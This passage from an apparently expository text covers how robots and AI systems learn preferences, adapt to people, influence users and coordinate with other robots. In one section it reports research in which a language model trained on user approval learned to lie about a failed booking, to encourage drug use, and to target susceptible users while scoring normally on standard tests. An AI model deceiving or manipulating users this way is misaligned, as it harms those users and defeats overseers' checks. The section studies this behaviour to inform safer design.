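The experimenters made the problem easier by choosing the correct aim themselves, showing it to the participants, and giving the robot only two features to consider, its speed and the one that mattered for the task. The robot also learned only for the current task. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a correction should carry over to the next one, which is the central question for a machine that learns in use. Someone who steers a cup away from a laptop might want the robot to keep cups away from all electronics, to keep them away from this laptop, or only to keep this overfull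 cup away. Williams notes in *Gentle nudges teach robots to better assist us* that the method could not yet change how long a task takes, so a push could not teach the robot to hurry.

Pushes are also imprecise. Someone who presses a robot arm down often tilts the cup or pulls it closer as well, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the push will infer preferences the person doesn't have. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. They have the robot update only the one feature that best matches the correction, so a person who wants two changes has to make two corrections.

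### The assistance game

A person who knows that a robot is learning can do more than correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the situation as a game between two players on the same side, now often called an assistance game. The game specifies

- the possible states of the world, and how likely each next state is after the players act
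- the actions open to the person and those open to the robot
- a set of possible aims g, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; g) for each aim, state s and pair of actions
- the probability of each starting state and aim, and a discount for later rewards

The person knows g from the start, while the robot has only the probabilities. Both then act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's aim. The robot's goal is therefore to serve that aim, whatever it turns out to be. If the robot instead copied the reward of someone it saw getting coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself.

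The shared reward gives an uncertain robot a reason to ask. Suppose that carrying the cup the right way is worth 10 points to the person, the wrong way is worth 0, and a question costs 1 point because it is a nuisance. With no evidence, guessing earns 5 points on average and asking earns 9. After one downward push, guessing "low" earns 8.8, so it is still slightly better to ask. After two pushes, guessing earns 9.8 and the robot should get on with the job. If a wrong choice could scald someone and cost 100 points, however, guessing would earn only about 8 even after two pushes, and the robot should ask again. (Hadfield-Menell and others later applied similar reasoning to whether a machine would let a person switch it off.)

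The robot of Bajcsy and colleagues lacked this incentive. To calculate fast enough for a moving arm, it planned with a single best guess of what the person wanted, as if all doubt would disappear at the next moment. They acknowledge that such a robot will not try to gather information. A product can therefore use preference inference without ever asking a question.

The game also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and a robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of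 each, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of teaching only in simulation, on a grid with 500 randomly chosen aims. A simulated teacher that visited several valuable spots gave the robot a better estimate of the aim than an expert that went straight to the best one. The robot learned most when it assumed the teacher would make a moderate amount of error. A robot that assumes a perfect teacher has trouble telling aims apart, because many aims lead to the same perfect path.

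The optimal solution assumes that person and robot agree in advance on how to interpret each other, which the paper itself describes as infeasible in practice. The solution was also hard to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person act rationally. This makes larger games solvable, but a family and its new robot still have no such agreement.

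### When the person adapts as well

People also change their behaviour to suit a machine. Human teams use this in cross-training, where members swap jobs to learn what their partners need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tested it with 36 participants on a task where the person places three screws and the robot drills them. Some people prefer to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled straight away. The experimenters asked each participant's preference and deliberately started the robot with a different plan.

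Both groups trained in a virtual workshop. One group alternated between placing screws and drilling. While they placed screws, the software updated its predictions of their next move, and while they drilled, it raised the reward for each drilling action they chose. The other group only placed screws and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad.

After cross-training, the robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions that participants wanted, compared with 75% in the other group. Participants who cross-trained also trusted the robot more (3.84 out of 5, compared with 2.82). Everyone then worked with a real robot arm. Among the 20 people who preferred the same strategy, those who had cross-trained moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds, 71% longer than the 3.2 seconds in the other group. They spent 7.2 seconds waiting for the robot, compared with 10.2. The paper reports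 a 41% decrease in waiting time, but its averages give 29%.

Swapping jobs let the robot see the whole drilling sequence the person wanted, which is more informative than a series of scores, and the sessions lasted slightly longer. The benefit may therefore have come more from better training than from the exchange of roles. Eight of the 36 participants also changed their preferred method during the training, which is a problem for any theory that treats a person's aim as fixed.

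A different problem arises if the robot's plan is better than the person's. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 51 participants used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each participant chose which bottle to take first. The experimenters then made the other bottle the better choice, as if the chosen one were too heavy. One group worked with a robot that followed their choice, and another with a robot that always went for the better bottle.

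The third group's robot estimated how likely each person was to switch to its goal when the two disagreed. Because it lost points for disagreeing, it kept to its own goal only with people who seemed likely to switch, and otherwise went along with the person's choice. By the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people in this group had switched to the better bottle. Only 2 of the 17 people with the obedient robot changed their choice at any point.

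People trusted the mutually adapting robot more than the one that ignored them, and trust in it did not differ significantly from trust in the obedient robot. But groups of 16 and 17 are too small to show that trust was equal. The experimenters also warned only the participants whose robots adapted that the robot "has a mind of its own", which may explain part of the difference in trust between the adapting robot and the one that ignored people. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) also found that teams were more effective with mutual adaptation than with a robot that only followed, without a loss of trust.

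The experimenters had told the robot which bottle was better. A toy or a car would not have that information, so it could just as well lead people to a worse choice. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews research on two-way adaptation in settings including rehabilitation, navigation and a dish-carrying robot on a dining table. The experiments with the cup, the screws and the bottles each gave people only a few trials, so they cannot show how people and robots would adapt to each other over months in one household.

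### Mistakes that repeat

The noisily rational model treats human error as random, but many real errors are systematic and don't cancel out as observations accumulate. Suppose a person who only wants speed leans on the robot's arm whenever they reach for the milk. After five such pushes, the robot with β = 1 gives "wants the cup low" a probability above 99.99%. More data has made the robot more confident in the wrong answer, so it no longer has any reason to ask the person what they want.

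The data also can't determine β and V separately, because the formula depends only on their product. Reversing the sign of both changes nothing, so a person who wants the cup low and pushes well produces exactly the same data as a person who wants it high and always pushes the wrong way. Designers exclude the second case by assuming that β is never negative, which is safe enough for cups. Subtler cases are harder to exclude. A driver who brakes late may like braking late or may be inattentive, and braking records alone aren't enough to tell which.

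One response is to use a better model of people. Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that people have limited memory and react to the robot's last few moves. In the bottle task, remembering one move was enough, because most people who switched did so in response to what the robot had just done. Such models help when designers know which errors to expect. Another response is to combine sources of evidence. The leaning person would answer "fast" if asked, so a robot that occasionally checks a confident conclusion could discover the mistake. It would have to ask on a schedule, because by its own calculation the question would not be worth the time.

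### An aim that is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the aims on the robot's list, so if the true aim is missing, the wrong ones still add up to 100%. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants cups to stay near the table and a robot whose features do not include distance from the table. When the person pushes down on the robot, it adjusts the weight it gives to some other feature that happened to change.

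Their solution is to stop fixing β in advance and infer it together with the aim. In the cup example, remove "wants the cup low", so that speed is the only aim left, and let β be either 1 or 0 with equal probability. If β = 1, a downward push has a probability of 0.09. If β = 0, it has a probability of one third, like each of the other two actions. After one push, the probability that β = 0 is

0.33 / (0.33 + 0.09) = 0.79

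and after two pushes it is 93%. When no aim on the list explains what the person is doing, β falls, and the robot can respond by learning little from the push. An earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), gives the reason for such caution. A correction that serves none of the listed aims looks irrelevant to the robot, and learning from it anyway changes the robot in ways the person did not intend.

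Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm, with both demonstrations and corrections, but only for planning movements with a handful of features. They also name a more basic limit, which is that the longer the list of aims, the more likely one of them fits any single push by accident. The robot may then need many corrections before it is clear that no aim on the list fits them all. A low β is also ambiguous, because it can come from a clumsy child or from one who wants something that isn't on the list. The robot can stop learning when β is low, but someone still has to add the missing feature.

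### Wishes that change

The assistance game treats a person's aim as constant, but Losey and colleagues observe that people's aims can change from day to day. A machine that weighs all past evidence equally will be slow to detect such a change. If someone pushes the cup down 20 times over a year and then starts to prefer speed, the robot with β = 1 needs 20 forward pushes just to return to even odds.

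Designers can let old evidence fade so that the person needs fewer pushes to correct the robot. But the robot then also loses wishes that someone expressed once and had no reason to repeat, such as keeping out of the baby's room. The trade-off between stability and plasticity therefore applies to wishes as well as skills. It is easier to manage for wishes, because an inferred preference may be only a few numbers. A product can store these preferences, show them to the owner and let the owner mark some as permanent.

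### Several people and one machine

Suppose one parent pushes the arm down and the other pushes it forward. The two pushes cancel out, and the robot returns to 50% for each aim. Both parents have been clear, but the robot models them as one undecided person.

If people use the machine one at a time, it can keep a separate profile for each. A car could do this for two drivers if it recognised which one was driving. Sharing a single profile is risky. Nikolaidis and Shah argue that a robot tuned to one worker is unlikely to suit the next, and Nguyen and colleagues list new users among the changes that make a frozen robot perform worse. The review of two-way adaptation includes a 2022 framework for AI that adapts to individual partners within a group.

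Profiles don't help when two people want different things at the same moment. If the robot averages their requests, people can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one person wants the cup at 20 centimetres and the other at 40. The average is 30, but the first person can get 20 by asking for 0. The robot can then no longer infer what people want from what they ask for. With three people, the robot could take the middle request instead, and nobody would gain by exaggerating as long as each preferred heights closer to their own. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention it as a possible extension for people with competing aims but do not develop it.

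Many products should rank people's wishes rather than seek a fair compromise between them. A parent's wishes should usually override a child's, and a technician's should override a passerby's. The machine can't infer this ranking from pushes and requests, so the maker or owner has to set it. The software also has to identify who is pushing, or a visitor can teach the robot as easily as its owner can.

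## Can a machine that learns from people's reactions end up steering them?

Preference inference treats a person's reaction as evidence of what they want. A simpler design treats the reaction itself as the reward, for instance by giving a toy one point for every minute of play. Such a machine may learn to change people instead of serving them. The argument has four premises:

1. The machine earns reward when a person reacts in a certain way.
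2. Its actions can change how that person reacts later, as well as give them what they want now.
3. Changing the person sometimes brings more reward than serving them.
4. The learning procedure can come across actions that change the person, and it keeps whatever raises the reward.

If all four hold, the machine can learn to steer people without anyone intending it. It needs no concept of manipulation to do so.

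### A toy that earns reward for play

Suppose a child gets up to leave a talking toy. If the toy says a plain goodbye and sings a closing song, the child stays for 3 more minutes. If it pleads with the child not to go, the child stays for 4 more minutes half the time and leaves at once the other half, which averages 2 minutes. A toy that learns to maximize only today's minutes will therefore learn to say goodbye rather than plead.

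Now suppose each plea also makes the child more attached, which adds half a minute of play on every later day. If the toy plans over H days, a plea today is worth

2 + 0.5 × (H − 1)

minutes, while a goodbye is still worth 3.

| Days the toy plans for | Value of a goodbye | Value of a plea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 | 3 | 16.5 |

With a horizon of four days or more, the toy learns to plead. The child and the reward are the same as before.

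Different assumptions reverse the result. Suppose a plea gains 5 minutes today but makes the child uneasy, which takes half a minute off every later day. A toy that counts only today's minutes now pleads, while a toy that plans for a week says goodbye, because the losses over the next six days reduce the plea's gain to 5 − 3 = 2 minutes. Designers can't choose a safe planning horizon without knowing how children respond over time.

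Testers have already found talking toys that discourage a child from leaving, but this behaviour can come from the toy's language model or the model's instructions, even if the toy does not learn in use.

### When a learner changes its own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, but also by driving away readers who are hard to predict or changing the interests of those who stay. Auto-induced shift isn't always bad. An effective collision alarm also changes its own data, because drivers who hear it crash less often.

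Krueger and colleagues distinguish incentives that exist from incentives a learner can pick up. In the first version of the toy example, pleading would bring more minutes over a month, but a toy that learns only from today's minutes cannot learn this. They call such an incentive hidden and showed that a small change in training can reveal it.

In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses between two moves, "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating loses half a point now but gains a whole point in the next round. The team set the learner to count only the current round, so it should always defect, and simple learners did. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still counted only the current round. Even without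 this selection, Q-learning, a standard method, failed to learn to defect in three of five runs. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so cooperating often coincided with the reward for having cooperated the round before.

A toy maker could create the same problem by accident if it trained each version of the software on single days of play, then kept the versions that were played with most after a month. The monthly selection would favour versions that foster attachment, even though the daily training could not.

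Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. With selection, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its readers' interests drifted faster and further. The team built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence that selection can speed up drift, but not that real readers change this way. Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that continual learning makes auto-induced shift worse, and points out that when feedback is implicit, the evaluation becomes part of what the machine learns from. A toy, for example, would learn from minutes of play and also be evaluated by them.

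### Which preferences count once they can move

Telling a machine to satisfy a person's preferences is ambiguous if the machine can change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the reward as R_θ(s, a), where s is the situation, a is the machine's action and θ is the person's present state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's action can affect the next θ as well as the next s.

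Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one earns the system −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. If showing him none is worth 0, the system is ahead after three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so, so no course of action is best by both standards.

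The mathematics can't settle which Bob is right. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano practice, the numbers can stay the same, yet many parents would want the machine to persist. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each:

| What the machine tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
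| Their preferences at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Their preferences at the start | The person may be unable to change their mind |
| The preferences they would have had without the machine | The machine can't help them develop better ones, and may still steer them |
| Their current preferences, with no influence on how these develop | The machine may have almost nothing left to do |
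| Their immediate reaction only | Clickbait still pays, and the machine is less capable |
| One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Only what every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | Often nothing but inaction qualifies |

Because a child's tastes ought to change, preserving a person's starting preferences may not be the safest of these options. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point about adults: a system that sticks closely to what its user used to want becomes less suitable as the user and society change.

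### Language models trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model is rewarded for users' approval. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played users who talked to it and gave a thumbs up or down. The team trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle.

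In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it. In the setting closest to steering, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this last setting unrealistic. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

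The team then made only 2% of the users in the drug-use setting susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their habits, while still advising everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. An average over all users can therefore look fine while a few receive harmful advice.

The remedies the researchers tried worked poorly. Safety examples had little effect even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

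The researchers simulated the users and wrote the weaknesses into them. Conversations usually lasted one or two steps. Extending them to as many as ten didn't make the harm significantly worse, which the team attributes to unstable training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system can learn to find and exploit a weakness through training, but it provides little evidence about whether a system could change a person over months.

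In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two newer models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The harmful content they measured, such as false claims about a product, became more common in nine of ten comparisons. Some of the increases were small. For one model, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. The same model's disinformation on social media became rarer. Real people preferred its new product descriptions to the old ones in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the commercial gain carried over from simulated customers to human ones. The study tested persuasion in a single choice and didn't measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

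Recent recommender research models individuals' reactions more closely. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains one model to predict how a particular user would respond to each item, for example by liking, sharing or disliking it. These predictions become the reward for a second model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns, without experimental evidence, that it could gradually move users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions.

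### Cars that plan for their effect on drivers

Influence can also be useful, and on the road it is hard to avoid. A self-driving car that only predicts where others will go and keeps out of their way may never get a gap in heavy traffic. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car plan for how drivers would respond to it. In simplified form, it chooses

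u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Here x is the traffic situation, u_R is the car's planned movement, R_R is the car's reward and u_H* is the human driver's predicted response to that plan. The software predicts that response from the driver's own reward, which it learns beforehand by inverse reinforcement learning.

In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car merged behind another driver when its planner treated that driver as a moving obstacle. When the planner included the driver's response, the car merged in front, because the planner predicted that the driver would brake. The car also blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation and were not programmed individually. A user study supported the claim that the car could get people to respond as planned.

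Backing up at a junction helps the other driver by making clear who should go. In later work, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had the car inch forward to see how the other driver would react (*Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, 2018). This revealed the person's driving style or attentiveness better than passive observation did. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) extends the idea to traffic flow, using self-driving cars to influence the people around them so that the road carries more vehicles. It also acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver.

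A driver who brakes for a merging car loses time so that the car can move ahead. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that cars planned in this way were becoming more aggressive, and proposes including courtesy in their planning.

However, people do not keep responding in the same way. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods with a drone, a robot arm and a car. The methods influenced people in the first few interactions, but people then adapted and avoided or ignored the robot. For example, a driver may speed up to close the gap after a car has cut them off several times. The paper's own method predicts this adaptation and plans around it. It maintained influence better than earlier methods over more than 25 interactions, in studies with 11 people and a drone and with 20 people in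 a driving simulation. People's resistance may therefore offer little protection against a machine that can predict it.

### Does the argument apply to physical products?

Evidence from physical products is thin. None of these studies observed a toy, car or maintenance machine on sale that had learned by itself to steer its users. The language-model experiments used simulated people for training. The robots and cars influenced real people, but their designers had deliberately built them to do so, and the cars maximised their own progress rather than anyone's approval.

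The argument also fails wherever the reward doesn't depend on a person's reaction. HIL-SERL rewards a robot when a camera image shows a finished task, so flattering the operator doesn't increase its reward. But a maintenance robot rewarded by technicians' ratings could, like the booking assistant, learn to report a repair as complete before anyone could check. Moflin's log of petting doesn't by itself make the robot choose actions that bring more petting. A talking toy with a frozen model and no stored reward has no reward to increase, although its maker may select future versions by how long children play.

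It is well established that machines can change what people do, at least for a while, as the bottle-clearing robot did. It is much less certain that they can change what people want over months, and the toy example was based on the assumption that they can.

A single machine may also have too little experience to learn how to steer people. Suppose a child's daily play varies with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and pleading adds one minute on average. The toy would need about 800 days with pleading and 800 without for that difference to be twice its standard error. A fleet of 1,600 toys could collect as much data in one day. Pooling data makes it easier to find ways of steering that work on most children, and with enough data a shared model could also learn which children are most susceptible.

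### Removing the incentive

A short horizon removes some reasons to steer people. A toy that learns to maximize only today's reward, for example, gains nothing from making a child more attached to it tomorrow. But it could still learn tricks that work immediately, and later selection among versions can bring the long-term incentive back. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners through different copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had made. This greatly reduced the problem in their simple tests but didn't work well in the simulated news service. Rotation would also be awkward for a toy that is sold on getting to know one child.

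A more direct remedy is to stop rewarding engagement. A toy could earn reward when a child finishes a puzzle, and a car when it completes a trip smoothly. The new reward must also be hard for the machine to influence. If the toy earned reward from the child's ratings of puzzles, it could learn to offer easy ones and praise every answer. Ratings from a parent a week later would be harder for the toy to influence, but they would arrive slowly and miss anything the parent didn't see.

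The maker can also limit what the machine may learn from. For example, a toy maker could let the toy learn which stories a child likes, but keep the wording of every goodbye fixed and discard all data recorded after the child says they want to stop. The toy would then never be rewarded for pleading. But if the reward were still minutes of play, the toy could learn to start its longest story just before bedtime. Blocking one tactic similarly led to a subtler one in the booking experiment, so such limits work best together with a different reward.

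*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for influence. It compares a person's expected preferences with the machine against those under a baseline, then limits both the shift in any single step and the total over time. In the first toy example, daily pleading makes play half a minute longer each day, which would stay within a daily limit of one minute. But the gap from the baseline keeps growing, and its running total reaches 27.5 minutes by day 11 and 33 by day 12, so a total budget of 30 minutes would stop the toy on day 12. The baseline is hard to establish because no one can observe the same child growing up without the toy. A maker could compare groups of children with and without it, but a group average could hide harm to a few susceptible children.

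*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that language models are currently trained on people's immediate preferences, without accounting for how those preferences may deteriorate. It proposes tracking people for longer and turning the results into limits or penalties during training. For a toy, that might mean checking whether a child finds it harder to stop playing after three months than in the first week.

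## How does a machine learn to work with other robots?

A robot that learns alone can usually treat its surroundings as stable, because a door that opened inwards yesterday will open inwards today. If the robots around it are also learning, their behaviour changes, and so each robot's surroundings change too. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, argue that this makes a team harder to prepare than a single robot. Training in varied simulations can prepare a single robot for unfamiliar conditions, but in a team, its teammates' behaviour is also uncertain and keeps changing.

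### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two robots approach a doorway from opposite sides. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they end up on the same side and collide. A pass earns each robot 1 point and a collision earns 0. If the other robot keeps left with probability p, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p. Neither side is better in itself, so each robot should do whatever the other will probably do.

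Now suppose both robots learn from their last meeting. Robot A kept left, robot B kept right, and they collided. Each learns that it should have done what the other did, so next time A keeps right, B keeps left and they collide again. They can go on swapping forever, although each responds sensibly to what it saw. If only B learned, one collision would be enough for them to agree. Some randomness also helps. If each robot changes sides with probability one half after a collision, there is a one-half chance that exactly one of them changes, and they take two more meetings on average to agree.

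Once two robots agree on which side to keep to, they have a convention, and neither gains by leaving it. But suppose one pair learns to keep left in one factory, while a second pair learns to keep right in another. Both pairs pass every test their engineers run. The company then moves all four robots into one building, where four of the six possible pairings collide. More learning may only move the problem, because a left-keeping robot that mostly meets right-keepers will switch sides and then collide with its old partner.

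*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) describes the general difficulty that agents trained separately may settle on incompatible strategies, because many shared tasks have several equally good ones.

### Working with strangers

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, asked how an agent could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without coordinating in advance. Stone's (2010) slides of the same title contrast this with ordinary teamwork, in which people practise together and engineers give robots a common language, a "locker room agreement". In an ad hoc team, other people have programmed the teammates. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and credits Stone and colleagues with the formal definition.

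*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) sets out the problem as researchers now treat it. The designer starts with a description of the task and a list, possibly incomplete, of the kinds of teammate the robot may meet. The robot then has to infer which kind it is dealing with and adapt its policy. There are three assumptions:

- the teammates have not coordinated beforehand
- the robot cannot control them
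- they are trying to cooperate

In the doorway example, suppose left-keepers and right-keepers are equally common, and each drifts towards its own side early in 90% of approaches. A robot that sees the other drift left can raise its probability that the other is a left-keeper from 50% to 90%, and keep left too. This applies Bayes' rule in the same way as learning a person's aim, and it has the same weakness, because it leaves out any robot that fits neither type, such as one that stops in doorways. The third assumption can also fail without anyone meaning harm, for instance when a delivery robot and a cleaning robot from different suppliers are each rewarded only for their own speed.

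A stricter version of the problem, zero-shot coordination, allows no time to adapt, so the robots must work well together at their first meeting.

### What happened in a simulated kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how well private conventions work with people. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Both cooks receive the same score. The team trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others within a population of agents. A third kind practised with a model of a human player, made by behavioural cloning from about 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen layout.

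Self-play has produced champions at Go and other contests. In a contest, an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. In one of the paper's small examples, an agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points because it assumes the human will choose the best option, but gets 1 when the human doesn't.

The agents that trained with each other scored very well together but far worse with a simulated human. The team then had 60 people each play in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The gap was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them.

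One kitchen, Coordination Ring, resembled the doorway. Agents trained with each other usually went only clockwise or only anticlockwise for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and waited while the person filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model could both lead and follow. Such problems may not show up in the score, because a team in which the person always gives way may still serve plenty of soup.

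*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people put plates on several counters, trained agents stopped making progress even in the easiest kitchen layout. The agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

### Training for partners nobody has met

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a way to train agents to avoid arbitrary choices. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates the idea with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't talk each pull one lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle arbitrarily on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match with probability 1/9 and score 0.11 on average.

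In other-play, the computer shuffles the labels of the nine interchangeable levers between the two partners during training. Pulling one of the nine then earns 1/9 on average, while pulling the tenth earns 0.9 every time, so every agent trained this way learns to pull the tenth.

When two robots meet at a doorway, neither left nor right stands out as the better choice. The two are mirror images, so with shuffled labels each scores one half on average. Somebody has to give the robots a way to break the tie, such as a rule that the one with the lower serial number goes first. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* points out that agents that avoid special conventions also have trouble with partners that use one. Such a robot could struggle in a plant where every other machine keeps right.

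Another remedy is to train with many different partners. Developers train several agents from different random starting points and save copies of each from early and late in training, so that some are clumsy. They then train the final agent to do well with all of them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) produces partners with different conventions. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, its agent was the only one of four to beat people's average score with an expert human partner. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

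Training partners may do a job in different ways but still all want the same result. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every training partner learned to make it. When a person wanted to cook tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners spoiled it. Training partners therefore also need different preferences, including preferences for inefficient choices.

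In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They first trained partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens. Even these partners picked up clashing conventions. At one spot in the Coordination Ring kitchen, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. The final agent practised with these partners. It also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard without predicting what the partner will do.

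Seventy-three people then played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. This agent scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating, even though it had never seen the kitchens and four of the other agents had trained in them. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner it used the closest pot, but with a less trained one it put its onion where it would complete at least one soup.

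This agent adapts during a game without changing its parameters. It is therefore an alternative to learning in use, and possibly a safer one for many products, because a developer can test the same fixed agent with hundreds of partners before selling it. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its performance depends on how varied its training partners and kitchens were. They also found that it tracks a partner's general skill rather than specific intentions.

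### From kitchens to physical teams

A late step in Overcooked wastes a moment, but if two robots are carrying a table, it can pull one of them over. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Heave-Ho*, had humanoid robots carry boxes and tables together without exchanging any network messages. One robot acts as leader. It chooses the next team skill from its camera image, such as lifting or stepping sideways, and speaks the command aloud. The others recognise the command, and all of them start at the next slot in a shared timetable, so small differences in when they hear it don't matter. Each robot's movements come from

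a_i = π_base(o_i) + π_θ(o_i, π_base(o_i))

where o_i is what robot i senses, π_base is a frozen general policy for movement and π_θ is a learned correction, identical in every robot. The correction was learned in simulation by pairs of robots, and if one of them failed, the attempt ended for both.

The teams succeeded in 92 of 100 real trials, though in some of the experiments a person chose the skills. When the trained planner chose them, a pair got through a narrow door in 6 of 10 trials and along an L-shaped corridor in 7 of 10. When a human operator chose them, the pair succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at the door and all 10 in the corridor. Teams that differed from the training pair carried a table in 37 of 40 trials. Some of these teams had four robots, and others included people or a different model of humanoid.

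Two comparisons help explain the results. In the first, each robot ran its own copy of another policy, but nothing synchronized their actions, and the team failed all 20 real trials. Identical software was therefore not enough without common timing. In the second, each robot used a separately learned correction instead of a shared one, and success in simulation fell from 94% to 22%.

In *Heave-Ho*, the engineers fixed the skills, the spoken commands and the timetable in advance, as a very thorough "locker room agreement". A robot from another maker could join only by adopting them. The robots also have to hear each other, which would be difficult in a noisy plant.

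Li and colleagues come closer to ad hoc teamwork. In their task, three robots chase two opponents that move twice as fast, so no robot can succeed by speed alone. Their training method estimates how much each available partner contributes to a team and picks partners in inverse proportion to that value. If three partners have values of 1, 2 and 4, the method picks them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time, so the robot practises most with the least helpful one. The policies worked on small drones and four-legged robots without further training, in new arenas and with unfamiliar teammates. However, the system relied on cameras around the arena to track every robot and a central planner to run the policy, equipment that few factories or homes have.

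### How a fleet learns

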